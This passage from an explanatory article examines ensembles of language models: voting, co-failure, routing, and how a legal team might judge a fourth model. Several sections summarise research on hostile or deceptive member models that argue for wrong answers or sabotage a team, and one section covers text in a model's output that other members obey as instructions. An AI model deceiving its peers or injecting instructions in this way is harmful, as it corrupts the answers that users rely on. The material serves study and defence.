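| | Ensemble 1 | Ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|
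| All three right | 60 | 70 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Ceiling for choosing among answers | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 90% | 70% |

In the first ensemble, all three models fail the same ten questions. In the second, each pair of models fails a different ten. The second ensemble has the higher ceiling, but its majority vote is less accurate than any of its members because two wrong models outvote the right one on 30 questions. The ceiling is the accuracy a perfect aggregator could achieve, and a vote may fall far short of it.

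In Chen's data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of mathematics problems. The observed rate was 5.2%.

| Task | Questions all models missed | Co-failure rate (95% interval) | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (67 models) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1) | 83.6% |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6) | 82.5% |
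| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0% (up to 3) | 84.6% |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0) | 77% |

The counts of all-wrong questions are small and the intervals are wide, so the order of the tasks is uncertain. The contrast between the two science rows is firmer, because it held when Chen compared the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options lowered the ceiling from 100% to 87.3%, but it also lowered the best model's score from 91% to 77%, so the room for improvement was 9 points with options and about 10 without. The potential gain from mixing depends on how far the ceiling lies above the best member, so a high co-failure rate does not by itself make mixing pointless.

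Getting close to a perfect router's score is the harder problem. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, a perfect router over 15 models would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points. Chen trained three routers to predict the right model from the text of the question. The best router achieved 9% of that gain, which could be chance, and the other two did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini was also asked to choose, given a description of every model's strengths. It picked the same model, the best one overall, for every question, so it gained nothing.

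### How often voting wins

Chen took a majority vote in each of the 455 groups of three that can be formed from fifteen models. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier benchmarks and 10 points less accurate on the harder MMLU-Pro. Most of these groups combined a strong model with weaker ones, as in the 90-70-70 example.

Mixed ensembles did better when their members were closer in accuracy. Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared answers from three of them with three answers from the best one. The mix scored 2.7 points higher on average, with gains of 1 to 5 points across 60 splits of the data. On competition mathematics, where errors overlapped more, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. The 2.7-point gain is over three answers from the best model, so it doesn't directly show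 the gain over asking that model once.

A month later, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Donghwan Kim, 2026; not the Kim of the leaderboard study) reported a larger audit, covering all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models on 356 MMLU-Pro questions. In every group, at least one other member correctly answered some questions that the best member missed, so oracle accuracy always exceeded the best member's accuracy. But the majority vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of groups.

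That figure slightly understates how often voting wins, because the best member was chosen on the same questions used to score the vote, and some models come out on top partly by luck. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, voting won in 18.71% of groups. This figure is more relevant to someone who must choose a model before seeing how it performs, but it still means that voting usually fails to beat the best member.

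The audit used only questions for which all 30 models gave a readable answer, and these were easier than the ones it dropped. The result changed little when each group was tested on the larger set of questions that its own members had answered readably, where 8.05% of groups won. The result also applies only to equal votes, so it does not rule out gains from a better aggregator. Often at least one model in a group had the right answer, but the vote did not select it.

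Kim also checked whether common measures of diversity could identify the winning groups. One of them, the share of questions that a pair did not both answer correctly, had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so groups that look diverse on this measure are mostly just inaccurate. After adjustment for accuracy, groups whose pairs failed together more often gained less from voting. But using this to tell a winning group from a losing one worked only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

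### Extra models, extra answers or extra wording

An ensemble can improve simply because it produces more answers. One way to test how much the different models contribute is to keep a single model and vary the question instead. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) compares the two approaches on yes-or-no questions. In the first, GPT-3.5 rewords each question in three ways, and a majority vote is taken over one model's answers to the three versions. In the second, three models vote on the same wording.

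Voting across GPT models scored 3.73 points below the best member on average, and voting across Llama models scored 10.53 points below. Voting across different wordings of the same question scored 1.35 points below the best single wording for the GPT models and 11.12 points above it for the Llama models. The 11.12-point gain overstates the benefit of rewording. Llama 2 scored under 10% on each reworded version of one set of yes-or-no questions, which suggests that most of its replies contained no recognisable answer. Voting raised its score to 39.4%, which was still below the 46.5% it scored on the original questions.

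The models are also old, and each mix came from one developer's family, so the experiment is weak evidence about mixing models from different developers. It still shows that a mixed ensemble should be compared with ways to get varied answers that use fewer resources.

*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, by the same Kim (October 2026), separated these effects more carefully. It gave an aggregator model 200 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires facts from several documents. The aggregator answered alone, with one candidate answer and two empty slots, with one candidate answer repeated three times, or with candidate answers from three different models. The candidates came from either a panel of fairly weak models or a stronger panel of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5.

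| Accuracy (%) | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator alone | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| One candidate | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| One candidate repeated three times | 38.8 | 58.7 |
| Three different candidates | 41.5 | 62.0 |

The weaker panel lowered the aggregator's accuracy by 5 points, and the stronger one raised it by 15.5. How much of that gain came from having different candidates depends on what they are compared with. In the stronger panel, three different candidates beat one candidate by 6.7 points, but beat the same candidate repeated three times by only 3.3. In the weaker panel, three different candidates were 3.7 points worse than one, but 2.7 points better than one repeated.

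The stronger candidates could use up to 65,536 tokens (fragments of text) to reason before answering, compared with 1,024 for the weaker ones, so the gap between the panels reflects computing effort as well as the choice of models. The 15.5 points are measured against the aggregator alone, so they do not show that the ensemble beat its best member. One of the three stronger models might have scored as well on its own.

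### Where mixing has helped

Some direct comparisons with the best member favour mixing. In *Balancing Act*, Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a two-layer mixture on seven benchmarks, using the same six models as Wang and colleagues. The mixture beat its best member on all seven. The gain was 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, 4.8 on MATH, and less than 1.4 on the four other tests scored by accuracy.

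On a set of hard school science questions, Llama-3-70B scored 90.5%, the next-best member 70.7%, and the mixture 91.9%. This is striking because a plain vote with five partners this weak could lose much of Llama's advantage. The summariser, only 65.9% accurate on these questions, evidently picked out good answers that it could not reliably produce. However, the comparison did not include repeated answers from Llama alone, so the small gain could have come from the extra drafts rather than from mixing models.

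The most favourable evidence on more recent models comes from medicine. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three "doctor" models that discussed a case and revised ranked lists of diagnoses. A supervisor, OpenAI's o4-mini, ended the discussion and wrote the final list. The mixed team had o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet as doctors, and each of the other teams had three copies of one of these. All the doctors received the same instructions, so the comparison isolates the choice of models quite well.

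On 498 rare-disease cases, the mixed team ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3%, compared with 37.6% for Gemini alone and 36.6% for the best team of copies of a single model. The mixed team had a larger lead in placing the right diagnosis in the top ten, which it did in 61.4% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the best of the others. Discussion among copies sometimes lowered accuracy. In one group of 88 cases, Gemini alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 47.7%, while a team of three Geminis did so in 43.2%.

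The mixed team's advantage varied a lot between sets of cases. In the smallest set, with 40 cases, the mixed team was right first time in 16, Gemini alone in 12 and the best team of copies in 14. In the largest, with 370 cases, Gemini alone was slightly ahead of the mixed team, by 36.2% to 35.7%. On 165 complex case reports from medical journals, the mixed team got 60 right first time and a team of three o4-minis got 59.

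Yuan and colleagues found that the mixed team kept its lead on the 40-case set when Gemini or Claude replaced o4-mini as supervisor. It also had the highest rate of correct first diagnoses when different software scored the rare-disease answers. Mixing seems to have helped on rare diseases, particularly in getting the correct diagnosis somewhere on a longer list, but the lead of one case in 165 on the journal reports is no evidence that it improved first diagnoses there.

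Mixed discussion also lost some correct answers. In 6.8% to 14.1% of all cases on every set but the smallest, the mixed team missed a correct diagnosis that the comparison model or team found. Yuan and colleagues describe a "consensus trap", in which one AI doctor starts with the right diagnosis and the other two gradually talk the group out of it. They recommend warning the user when the models strongly disagree and leaving the decision to a clinician.

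### Choosing members that complement each other

The unfavourable averages include many groups that nobody would choose deliberately. An owner who has some questions with known answers can use them to look for members that correct one another. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* tests this idea with a summariser, which combines answers from models called proposers. For several summarisers on competition mathematics, the proposer that improved the result most was not the most accurate and was sometimes weak on its own.

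Choosing the most accurate models can fail because they may all contribute the same information. Choosing the models that disagree most can also fail, since inaccurate models disagree with all the others. The paper also constructs an artificial case in which two proposers appear to answer at random, but the summariser can always find the correct answer by combining their answers with information that only it has. Any method that scores the proposers without the summariser would reject both.

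Trying every combination is rarely practical, since choosing five proposers from 20 gives 15,504 possible teams. The paper's method builds the team one member at a time, adding whichever proposer helps most on a few hundred labelled questions. One version runs the summariser to measure this, and the other needs less compute because it checks only how well the proposers' answers predict the correct answer. Both were more consistent across tests than choosing by accuracy or diversity. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best team, because adding a member can lower the summariser's accuracy.

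Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a similar step-by-step method, each time adding the model whose answers give the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen members already provide. With the same number of queries, this method beat other selection methods on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews. Turkmen and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the error of an ensemble of correlated models. According to Chen, this limit is too optimistic for large ensembles because it relies on the same pairwise model that underestimated the co-failure rate in mathematics.

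### When the fourth contract model would pay

The legal department can apply these findings to its yes-or-no clauses with two comparisons. It needs a set of clauses that its lawyers have already checked, divided into those on which the three current models disagree and those on which they agree.

The fourth model should decide the clauses on which the other three disagree only if it is right on those clauses more often than their majority is. If the three models are each 80% accurate with independent errors, they disagree on 48% of clauses, and the majority is right on 80% of those. A fourth model that is right on 90% of them, and decides them alone, raises the panel's overall accuracy from 89.6% to 94.4%. Giving it an ordinary vote and settling ties by coin toss would raise accuracy only to 92%.

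Suppose the fourth model, from an outside developer, decides only the clauses on which the three current models split. The panel then beats the fourth model alone only if the three are right more often than the fourth on the clauses where they agree. Otherwise the department should use the fourth model alone. If errors are independent, the three are right on 98.5% of the clauses where they agree, so a fourth model with 90% accuracy is better as an addition than as a replacement. Shared errors can reverse this. If one clause in ten traps all three current models, as in the earlier example, their unanimous answers are right only 86.2% of the time. If the fourth model is right on 90% of every kind of clause, including those that trap the other three, the panel's accuracy is 87.2%, lower than the 90% the fourth model would achieve alone.

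The department could still keep the trio in that case and send a clause to a lawyer whenever the fourth model disagrees with the trio's unanimous answer. This would happen on about 15% of clauses, and the trio would be wrong on 59% of those clauses. If the lawyers always decide correctly, overall accuracy would rise to 96.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a lawyer's time costs compared with a missed liability clause.

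These comparisons need a fair number of checked clauses. If errors were independent, a set of 200 would contain about 96 splits, and a model's measured accuracy on 96 clauses can easily be off by 4 points. An apparent 4-point advantage is therefore not a good reason to sign a contract with a new vendor. The department should also run the same test on another answer from its best current model, perhaps with the question reworded, because that may bring some of the same gain without an outside model.

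## How much harm can one bad member do?

A weak member tries to answer correctly but is often wrong. A faulty member has something broken, such as a host that cuts its input short or a setting that makes it answer "no" to everything. A hostile member gives wrong answers because someone wants it to, and that person may also choose when. The ensemble's owner sees only wrong answers in all three cases, but the harm these members can do is very different.

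### One bad vote in five

Five independent members that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions produce a majority that is right 94.2% of the time. Suppose one of them is replaced. As on the four-model contract panel, at least three of the other four are right on 81.9% of questions (0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2), which settles the result. On another 15.4% (6 × 0.8² × 0.2²) the four split evenly and the fifth member decides. If its accuracy is *q*, the panel's accuracy is

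0.819 + 0.154 × *q*

| Fifth member | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, like the others | 94.2% |
| Weak, right 60% of the time | 91.1% |
| Guesses at random | 89.6% |
| Removed, with ties settled by coin toss | 89.6% |
| Always wrong | 81.9% |

A member that guesses lowers the vote's accuracy no more than a missing member does. One that is always wrong lowers it by 12.3 points, to 81.9%, and removing that member recovers 7.7 points. That is the most harm a single member can do to this vote, and few could do that much, because a member would have to identify every right answer to avoid it every time. Two members that are always wrong would reduce accuracy to 51.2%.

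These averages can hide a faulty member. Suppose one clause in ten exposes the company to unlimited liability, and the fifth member always answers "no". That member is right on 90% of clauses, and the panel's overall accuracy rises to 95.7%. But the share of dangerous clauses that the panel misses rises from 5.8% to 18.1%.

A hostile member could do the same damage on a few chosen clauses and vote normally on the rest, which would barely change its record. A member that earns trust before it misbehaves is even harder to catch.

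For the legal department's panel of three, the harm from a bad fourth model depends on how the panel handles ties. If the fourth model is always wrong and a coin toss settles ties, accuracy falls from 89.6% to 70.4%. If ties go to a lawyer instead, the panel gives a wrong answer without warning on 10.4% of clauses, the same rate as the original three models. The bad model still wastes a lot of the lawyer's time, because 38.4% of clauses now end in a tie.

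### When members read one another's answers

In a vote, a bad member controls only its own vote, but in a debate the others read its argument, and several of them may switch to wrong answers. This can happen even if the bad member isn't hostile. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that adding a weaker model to a debate with a stronger one can give a worse result than no discussion.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested a case much like an outside model joining an ensemble. Three copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B debated 262 hard mathematics problems over five rounds. The researchers then replaced one copy with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which either answered honestly or had instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

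| Third member | Honest members' answers that changed in the first revision | Share of those changes that ended in a wrong answer | Honest members' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 90% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues measure harm by the share of changes that end in a wrong answer. Adding an honest outside model improves that measure by 53.9 points, while adding a hostile one worsens it by only 0.9. By their formula, adding an outside model is worthwhile unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 53.9 / (53.9 + 0.9), or about 98%.

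That threshold is far too high. The hostile member made the Llamas change their answers more than three times as often, so changes to a wrong answer rose from 11% of all answers to about 40%. The honest newcomer raises final accuracy by 29 points and the hostile one lowers it by 20, which puts the threshold at 29 / (29 + 20), or 59%. This figure applies only to one simple kind of hostile member. The honest newcomer's gain may also come more from its ability than from its having a different developer, because gpt-oss-120b is a newer and stronger model than Llama-3.1-70B.

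Stronger members were harder to mislead. When GPT-4.1 replaced Llama in the same experiment, the hostile newcomer hardly changed how often members revised their answers, and the share of revisions that ended in a wrong answer rose only from 74% to 76%.

An honest outside model can also protect a panel that already has a hostile member. The team took the problems that every honest member got right at first and counted how often at least one honest member ended up wrong. This happened on 13.6% of those problems in the all-honest Llama panel and on 30.8% when one Llama was hostile. Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llamas with gpt-oss-120b cut the figure to 6.1%. Part of the drop may come from gpt-oss-120b being one of the two members counted, since it may rarely switch away from a right answer.

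### One deceptive member among seven

A mixture of agents gives a bad member another way to influence the result, because a single summariser writes the final answer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested this with seven models. Three wrote drafts, three more read those drafts and wrote new ones, and a summariser produced the answer.

One test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. Six drafting models had the passage, while the summariser had only their arguments. Honest drafting models also had the right answer and argued for it without naming it. Some bad members were merely misinformed because they received a wrong answer as if it were right. Others also argued against the right answer and could invent support for their case.

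With Llama-3.1-70B as summariser, six honest members brought accuracy to 97.4%. One misinformed member in the second layer lowered it to 96.4%, and one deceptive member lowered it to 87.8%. With three bad members spread over both layers, accuracy was 78.6% when they were misinformed and 39.2% when they were deceptive. A deceptive member can therefore do much more harm than a misinformed one that makes the same mistake.

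Wolf and colleagues found the most severe harm when they split the passage among the members, so that none had all of it, and used the weaker Mixtral-8x22B as summariser. One deceptive member then reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that Mixtral scored with no help. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, one deceptive member removed the whole benefit of mixing. It reduced the ensemble's win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%, while the summariser alone scored 38.1%.

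Three deceptive members reduced accuracy to 23.2% when placed in the first layer, but only to 64.2% when placed in the second. Those in the first layer influenced every honest member that read their drafts, while those in the second read honest drafts, which made their own less deceptive. When Wolf and colleagues stopped deceptive members from using earlier drafts, those closest to the summariser did the most harm instead.

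Removing the bad member's text before the summariser saw it raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points in the split-passage tests, even though this also removed part of the passage. In the Mixtral case, accuracy returned to about 89%. Losing that part of the passage therefore lowered accuracy by around 3 points, compared with 48 for the deception.

In practice the owner does not know which text to remove. Wolf and colleagues tried four defences that do not need to know, on the Mixtral case:

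| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the summariser which drafts resemble each other | 55% |
| Summarise every subset of the drafts, then take a majority vote | 61% |
| Summarise every subset, drop the smaller group of similar results, summarise the rest | 80% |
| Sort the drafts into two groups by similarity and drop the smaller group | 82% |

The last two also restored the full win rate on AlpacaEval. Both treat the odd one out as the bad one. With three drafts split into two groups, dropping the smaller group discards one draft on every question, even when no model is lying. If an honest outside model were the only one with the right answer, that answer would be discarded too.

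### A team that diluted its saboteur

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. The members, copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, discussed the ranking for four rounds, and a majority vote over their final answers decided the team's ranking. Each team's score was the total number of places by which the items in its ranking differed from their positions in an expert ranking.

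These teams made poor use of their experts. On the Moon task, a member that had the expert reasoning made an error of 14.8 on its own, but its team made an error of 25.4, even after the researchers told everyone who the expert was. The other members tended to propose compromises between their own views and the expert's, and the more they did so, the further the team fell behind the expert.

In a separate test, Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do worse. The team's error barely rose. The researchers suggest that compromise weakened the saboteur's influence, as it had weakened the expert's. They ran each condition only three times and did not test this explanation directly, so the result is only suggestive.

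The scoring could explain some of the contrast with Wolf and colleagues. If three members correctly rank an item 3rd and a saboteur ranks it 15th, the average is 6th, which is off by three places instead of twelve. A multiple-choice question has no partly right answer, so a summariser that accepts a bad argument gets the question wrong.

Each of Pappu's honest members also kept a vote in the final decision, while Wolf's ensemble depended on one summariser that could not check claims against the passage. Lack of access to the passage is not the whole explanation, because the AlpacaEval summariser could judge the question for itself and still lost 11 points. And the saboteur's ranking was as bad as possible, so it may have been easier to dismiss than a plausible wrong answer.

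No experiment has varied these differences one at a time. Discussion among members with their own answers is not enough protection, since a hostile member halved the honest members' accuracy in the Llama debates. A final vote can't help much if most of the voters have already switched to a wrong answer.

### Agreement is not correctness

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the computer scientists Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied how the honest members of a group can reach the same decision when the others may do anything, including telling different members different things. They proved that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* bad ones, so it needs at least four members to withstand one bad member and seven to withstand two.

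Three members are too few to guarantee that the honest ones agree if one may be lying. Suppose A tells B and C whether to approve a clause, and B and C compare what they heard. B heard "approve", but C reports hearing "reject". Either C is lying about an honest A, or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. B should follow A in case A is honest, so B approves. But if A is the liar, C is honest and did hear "reject", so C follows A for the same reason and rejects, and the two honest members reach different decisions. With a fourth member, each honest member can take the majority of three reports. Three members are enough if they can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge.

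Most ensembles avoid this problem because one program collects all the answers and applies one rule to them. The theorem does not cover the harder question of whether the decision is right. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from causing a bad decision, but found "bad" too hard to define formally. They pointed out that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only if the loyal members are almost evenly split, and argued that in that case neither choice is bad. That may be reasonable for generals, but a question about a contract clause has a right answer however the panel splits. The panel in the first example has five members, one more than the four needed to withstand one bad member, yet it is wrong on 18.1% of questions.

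*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats models' errors as accidental rather than hostile, so it requires only 2*f* + 1 members and a majority vote. The vote gives the right answer only when no more than *f* members are wrong, whatever the reason, and that is hard to guarantee when members share errors.

Groups of language models can also fail to agree when agreement is possible. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of Qwen models to settle on one of their starting numbers, with nothing at stake. Only 41.6% of runs succeeded when every member was honest. Adding bad members mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid result.

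In a similar game, Anand and Pappas (*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 2026) found that groups large enough to satisfy the theorem still often failed to agree. Agreement became nearly certain when software removed the highest and lowest proposals before each member saw the rest. However, the bad members were instructed to push towards the extremes, which are what the filter removes. Written answers have no highest or lowest, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) has each member filter what it receives by an estimate of confidence instead.

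Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* that language models can exceed the classical limit. In their tests, groups of seven often reached the right answer with six "malicious" members. But the malicious members were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and the study scored correctness instead of agreement. In one mathematics test, 63% of the members' answers were right before any discussion, a figure that could not have exceeded 14% if six of the seven had always been wrong. Each task had only ten questions, which the team picked because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. The result shows that one good model can sometimes correct several weak ones, but does not contradict the theorem.

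Zheng and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to confident members. When the method measured confidence from the models' internal activity, accuracy rose from 14% to 100% in groups where every member could see every other. With self-reported confidence, the only kind available with black-box access, accuracy on a safety test rose only from 26% to 30% in the same arrangement and fell in several others. A truly hostile member could also misreport its confidence.

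### How a small bias spreads

A member can also mislead a group without being clearly wrong. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discuss which stocks to buy. When the models' output had little randomness, an initial leaning towards American companies became the group's consensus within one or two rounds. Groups of GPT-3.5 judges came to favour GPT-3.5's answers in the same way.

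Okawa explains this with a model from the physics of magnets. Let *m* be the group's average position between two options, from −1 to 1. Leaving out random noise, the position in the next round is

tanh( *k* × *m* + *b* )

where *b* is the members' own bias and *k* is the pull of the other members' answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The pull grows with how readily members conform and how many answers they see, and it shrinks as their output becomes more random.

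With a slight bias of *b* = 0.05, members answering alone would split 52.5% to 47.5%. Discussion moves the group to about 55% to 45% if *k* is 0.5, and to about 98% to 2% if *k* is 2. The change in behaviour comes at around *k* = 1, though it is more gradual in small groups. In very small groups, chance in the first answers may also matter more than such a slight bias.

Mixing models weakened the effect. Across a range of biases, groups of three copies of one model ended with average positions between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. This is evidence for mixed ensembles. However, the task had no right answer, so the result does not show that mixed groups would be more accurate.

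### Text that other members obey

Besides answers and reasons, an outside model's output can contain text that other members follow as an instruction, because language models receive instructions and reading material as one stream of text and do not reliably keep the two apart. The outside model may not be hostile, since it could have copied the text from a document it was reading. The possible harm depends on what the other members can do, so limits on their permissions are important when they are agents.

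The legal department can prevent this by passing on only the outside model's "yes" or "no", without its reasoning. The voting arithmetic then applies again, and one bad member can affect only its own vote. However, the other members can no longer learn from an honest newcomer's reasoning, which may have been what raised the Llama panel's accuracy by 29 points.

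## How can a group work out how reliable a newcomer is?

The weight a newcomer's vote deserves depends on its error rate, which a group rarely knows when a model joins. The most direct way to estimate it is to test the newcomer on questions the group's owner already has answers to. Without an answer key, the owner has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how the newcomer's answers compare with other members' answers, its past performance and its stated confidence.

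### Questions with known answers

Suppose the legal department gives the fourth model 200 clauses that its lawyers have already checked, and the model gets 170 right, or 85%. Another 200 clauses would have produced a slightly different score. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the typical size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is

√( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

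Here the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the 85% estimate has a margin of error of about five points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many checked clauses, or 800.

The department mostly wants to know whether the newcomer is better than a model it already has. Testing both on the same clauses helps because neither can get an easier set by luck. Suppose the best current model gets 80% of the same 200 clauses right. The newcomer gets 20 clauses right that the current model gets wrong, but misses 10 that the current model gets right. The newcomer's 5-point lead has a margin of error of 5.3 points, so it could still be chance. With a separate set of 200 clauses for each model, the margin would be 7.4 points.

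Rare but important cases need their own test. If one clause in ten exposes the company to unlimited liability, a random set of 200 contains only about 20 of them. A newcomer that catches 17 of these also scores 85%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. The department should therefore add more of these clauses to the test and score them separately. Even a large test can miss behaviour that its questions rarely trigger.

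A public benchmark may have thousands of questions, which makes the sampling error small, but that error only describes how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, tested a system that chooses among 18 models' answers. The system picked a correct program for 95% of the short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, but for only 28% of problems in the hard part of BigCodeBench. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, found that their models' relative performance also varied between tasks, so they had to rank the models separately for emotion labelling, mathematics and programming.

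A model may also have seen a public benchmark's answers during training. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, avoided this by asking about events after the models' training data ended. The department can similarly test a model on recent, unpublished contracts. It should also use the same prompt and settings that the panel will use.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

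Checked clauses are expensive, while unchecked ones are plentiful. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It has four steps:

1. Guess the right answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each member's error rate by comparing its answers with the guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to members with lower error rates.
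4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The full method gives each member a table, called a confusion matrix, that records how often the member gives each answer for each true answer. This would expose a member that always answers "no", because its error rate would be 0% when the truth is "no" and 100% when it is "yes". The simpler example below gives each member a single error rate and assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common.

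Suppose the four contract models read 10,000 unchecked clauses. The three current models are right 80% of the time and the newcomer 90%, with independent errors, but the department doesn't know this. It sees only how the votes fall:

| How the four models vote | Clauses |
|---|---|
| All four agree | 4,616 |
| The newcomer disagrees with the other three | 584 |
| One current model disagrees with the other three | 3,552 |
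| Two against two | 1,248 |

The first guess is that the majority is right and that each side of a tie is half right. The newcomer then counts as wrong on 584 clauses plus half of the 1,248 ties, or 1,208 in total, so its estimated accuracy is 87.9%. Each current model counts as wrong on a third of the 3,552 clauses plus half of the ties, or 1,808 in total, so its estimated accuracy is 81.9%.

The third step uses the odds from the weighted vote. The newcomer's odds of being right are now 0.879 / 0.121, or 7.3 to 1, and each current model's are 4.5 to 1. In a tie, the newcomer and one current model give one answer, and the other two current models give another. One current model on each side cancels out, so the newcomer's side is 7.3 / 4.5 = 1.6 times as likely to be right as the other side. The probability that the newcomer's side is right therefore rises from 50% to 62%, which raises the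 newcomer's estimated accuracy in the next round.

| Estimated accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each current model | 81.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Newcomer | 87.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 90.0 |

The estimates reach the true values without a single checked clause. The department now knows to let the newcomer decide ties.

The method works best when there are only a few possible answers. *Best-of-∞* (2025) points out that competition mathematics problems with answers from 0 to 999 would require a confusion matrix with a thousand rows for each member. The method also needs at least three members. With two, the votes show how often the members disagree but not which one is wrong. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to just two language models classifying code comments, using 400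 labels from human annotators to set the starting error rates.

### When shared errors look like accuracy

The calculation above relies on the members' errors being independent. Suppose instead that the three current models always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, while the newcomer is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs. All four models agree on 7,400 of the 10,000 clauses, and the newcomer disagrees with the other three on the remaining 2,600.

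The first guess always matches the three current models, so their estimated accuracy is 100% and the newcomer's is 74%. Reweighting gives the three even more influence, so the second round changes nothing. But the newcomer is actually right on 1,800 of the 2,600 clauses where it disagrees. The method rates the models that fail together highest, and a group that followed it might reject the one model that could correct them.

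Real models share only some of their errors, so the effect is usually milder. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On one set of 1,000 items, a majority vote was right on 72.0%, and the Dawid-Skene method lowered this to 70.7%. On another set, where each item had two possible answers, the method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy on other items with known answers gave at most 72.2% on the first set, so poor estimates of reliability were only part of the problem. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

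Agreement among all nine models was also weaker evidence than it looked. When they all agreed on the first set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagree. But the models' errors were nearly as closely related on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap.

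Knowing the correct answers for a few clauses can help a great deal. In the example with three identical models, checking 100 random clauses would reveal about 20 errors by the trio and 10 by the newcomer, enough to cast serious doubt on their ratings of 100% and 74%. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study that uses several models to check financial reports against accounting standards, cites earlier research in which even small amounts of verified data substantially improved estimates of annotators' quality. The sample has to include clauses on which the panel was unanimous, because shared errors go unnoticed there.

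### Peer prediction

Another approach that needs no answer key rewards a member whose answers help predict the others' answers. Economists call this peer prediction, and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described it in 2005 as a way to elicit honest feedback when nobody can verify it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It uses the relationships between the models' answers to combine them, and reports better results than the Dawid-Skene method.

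Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely another member is to give a certain answer. It then reads the newcomer's answer and estimates again. The newcomer's score is

ln( probability after reading / probability before reading )

for the answer that the other member actually gave.

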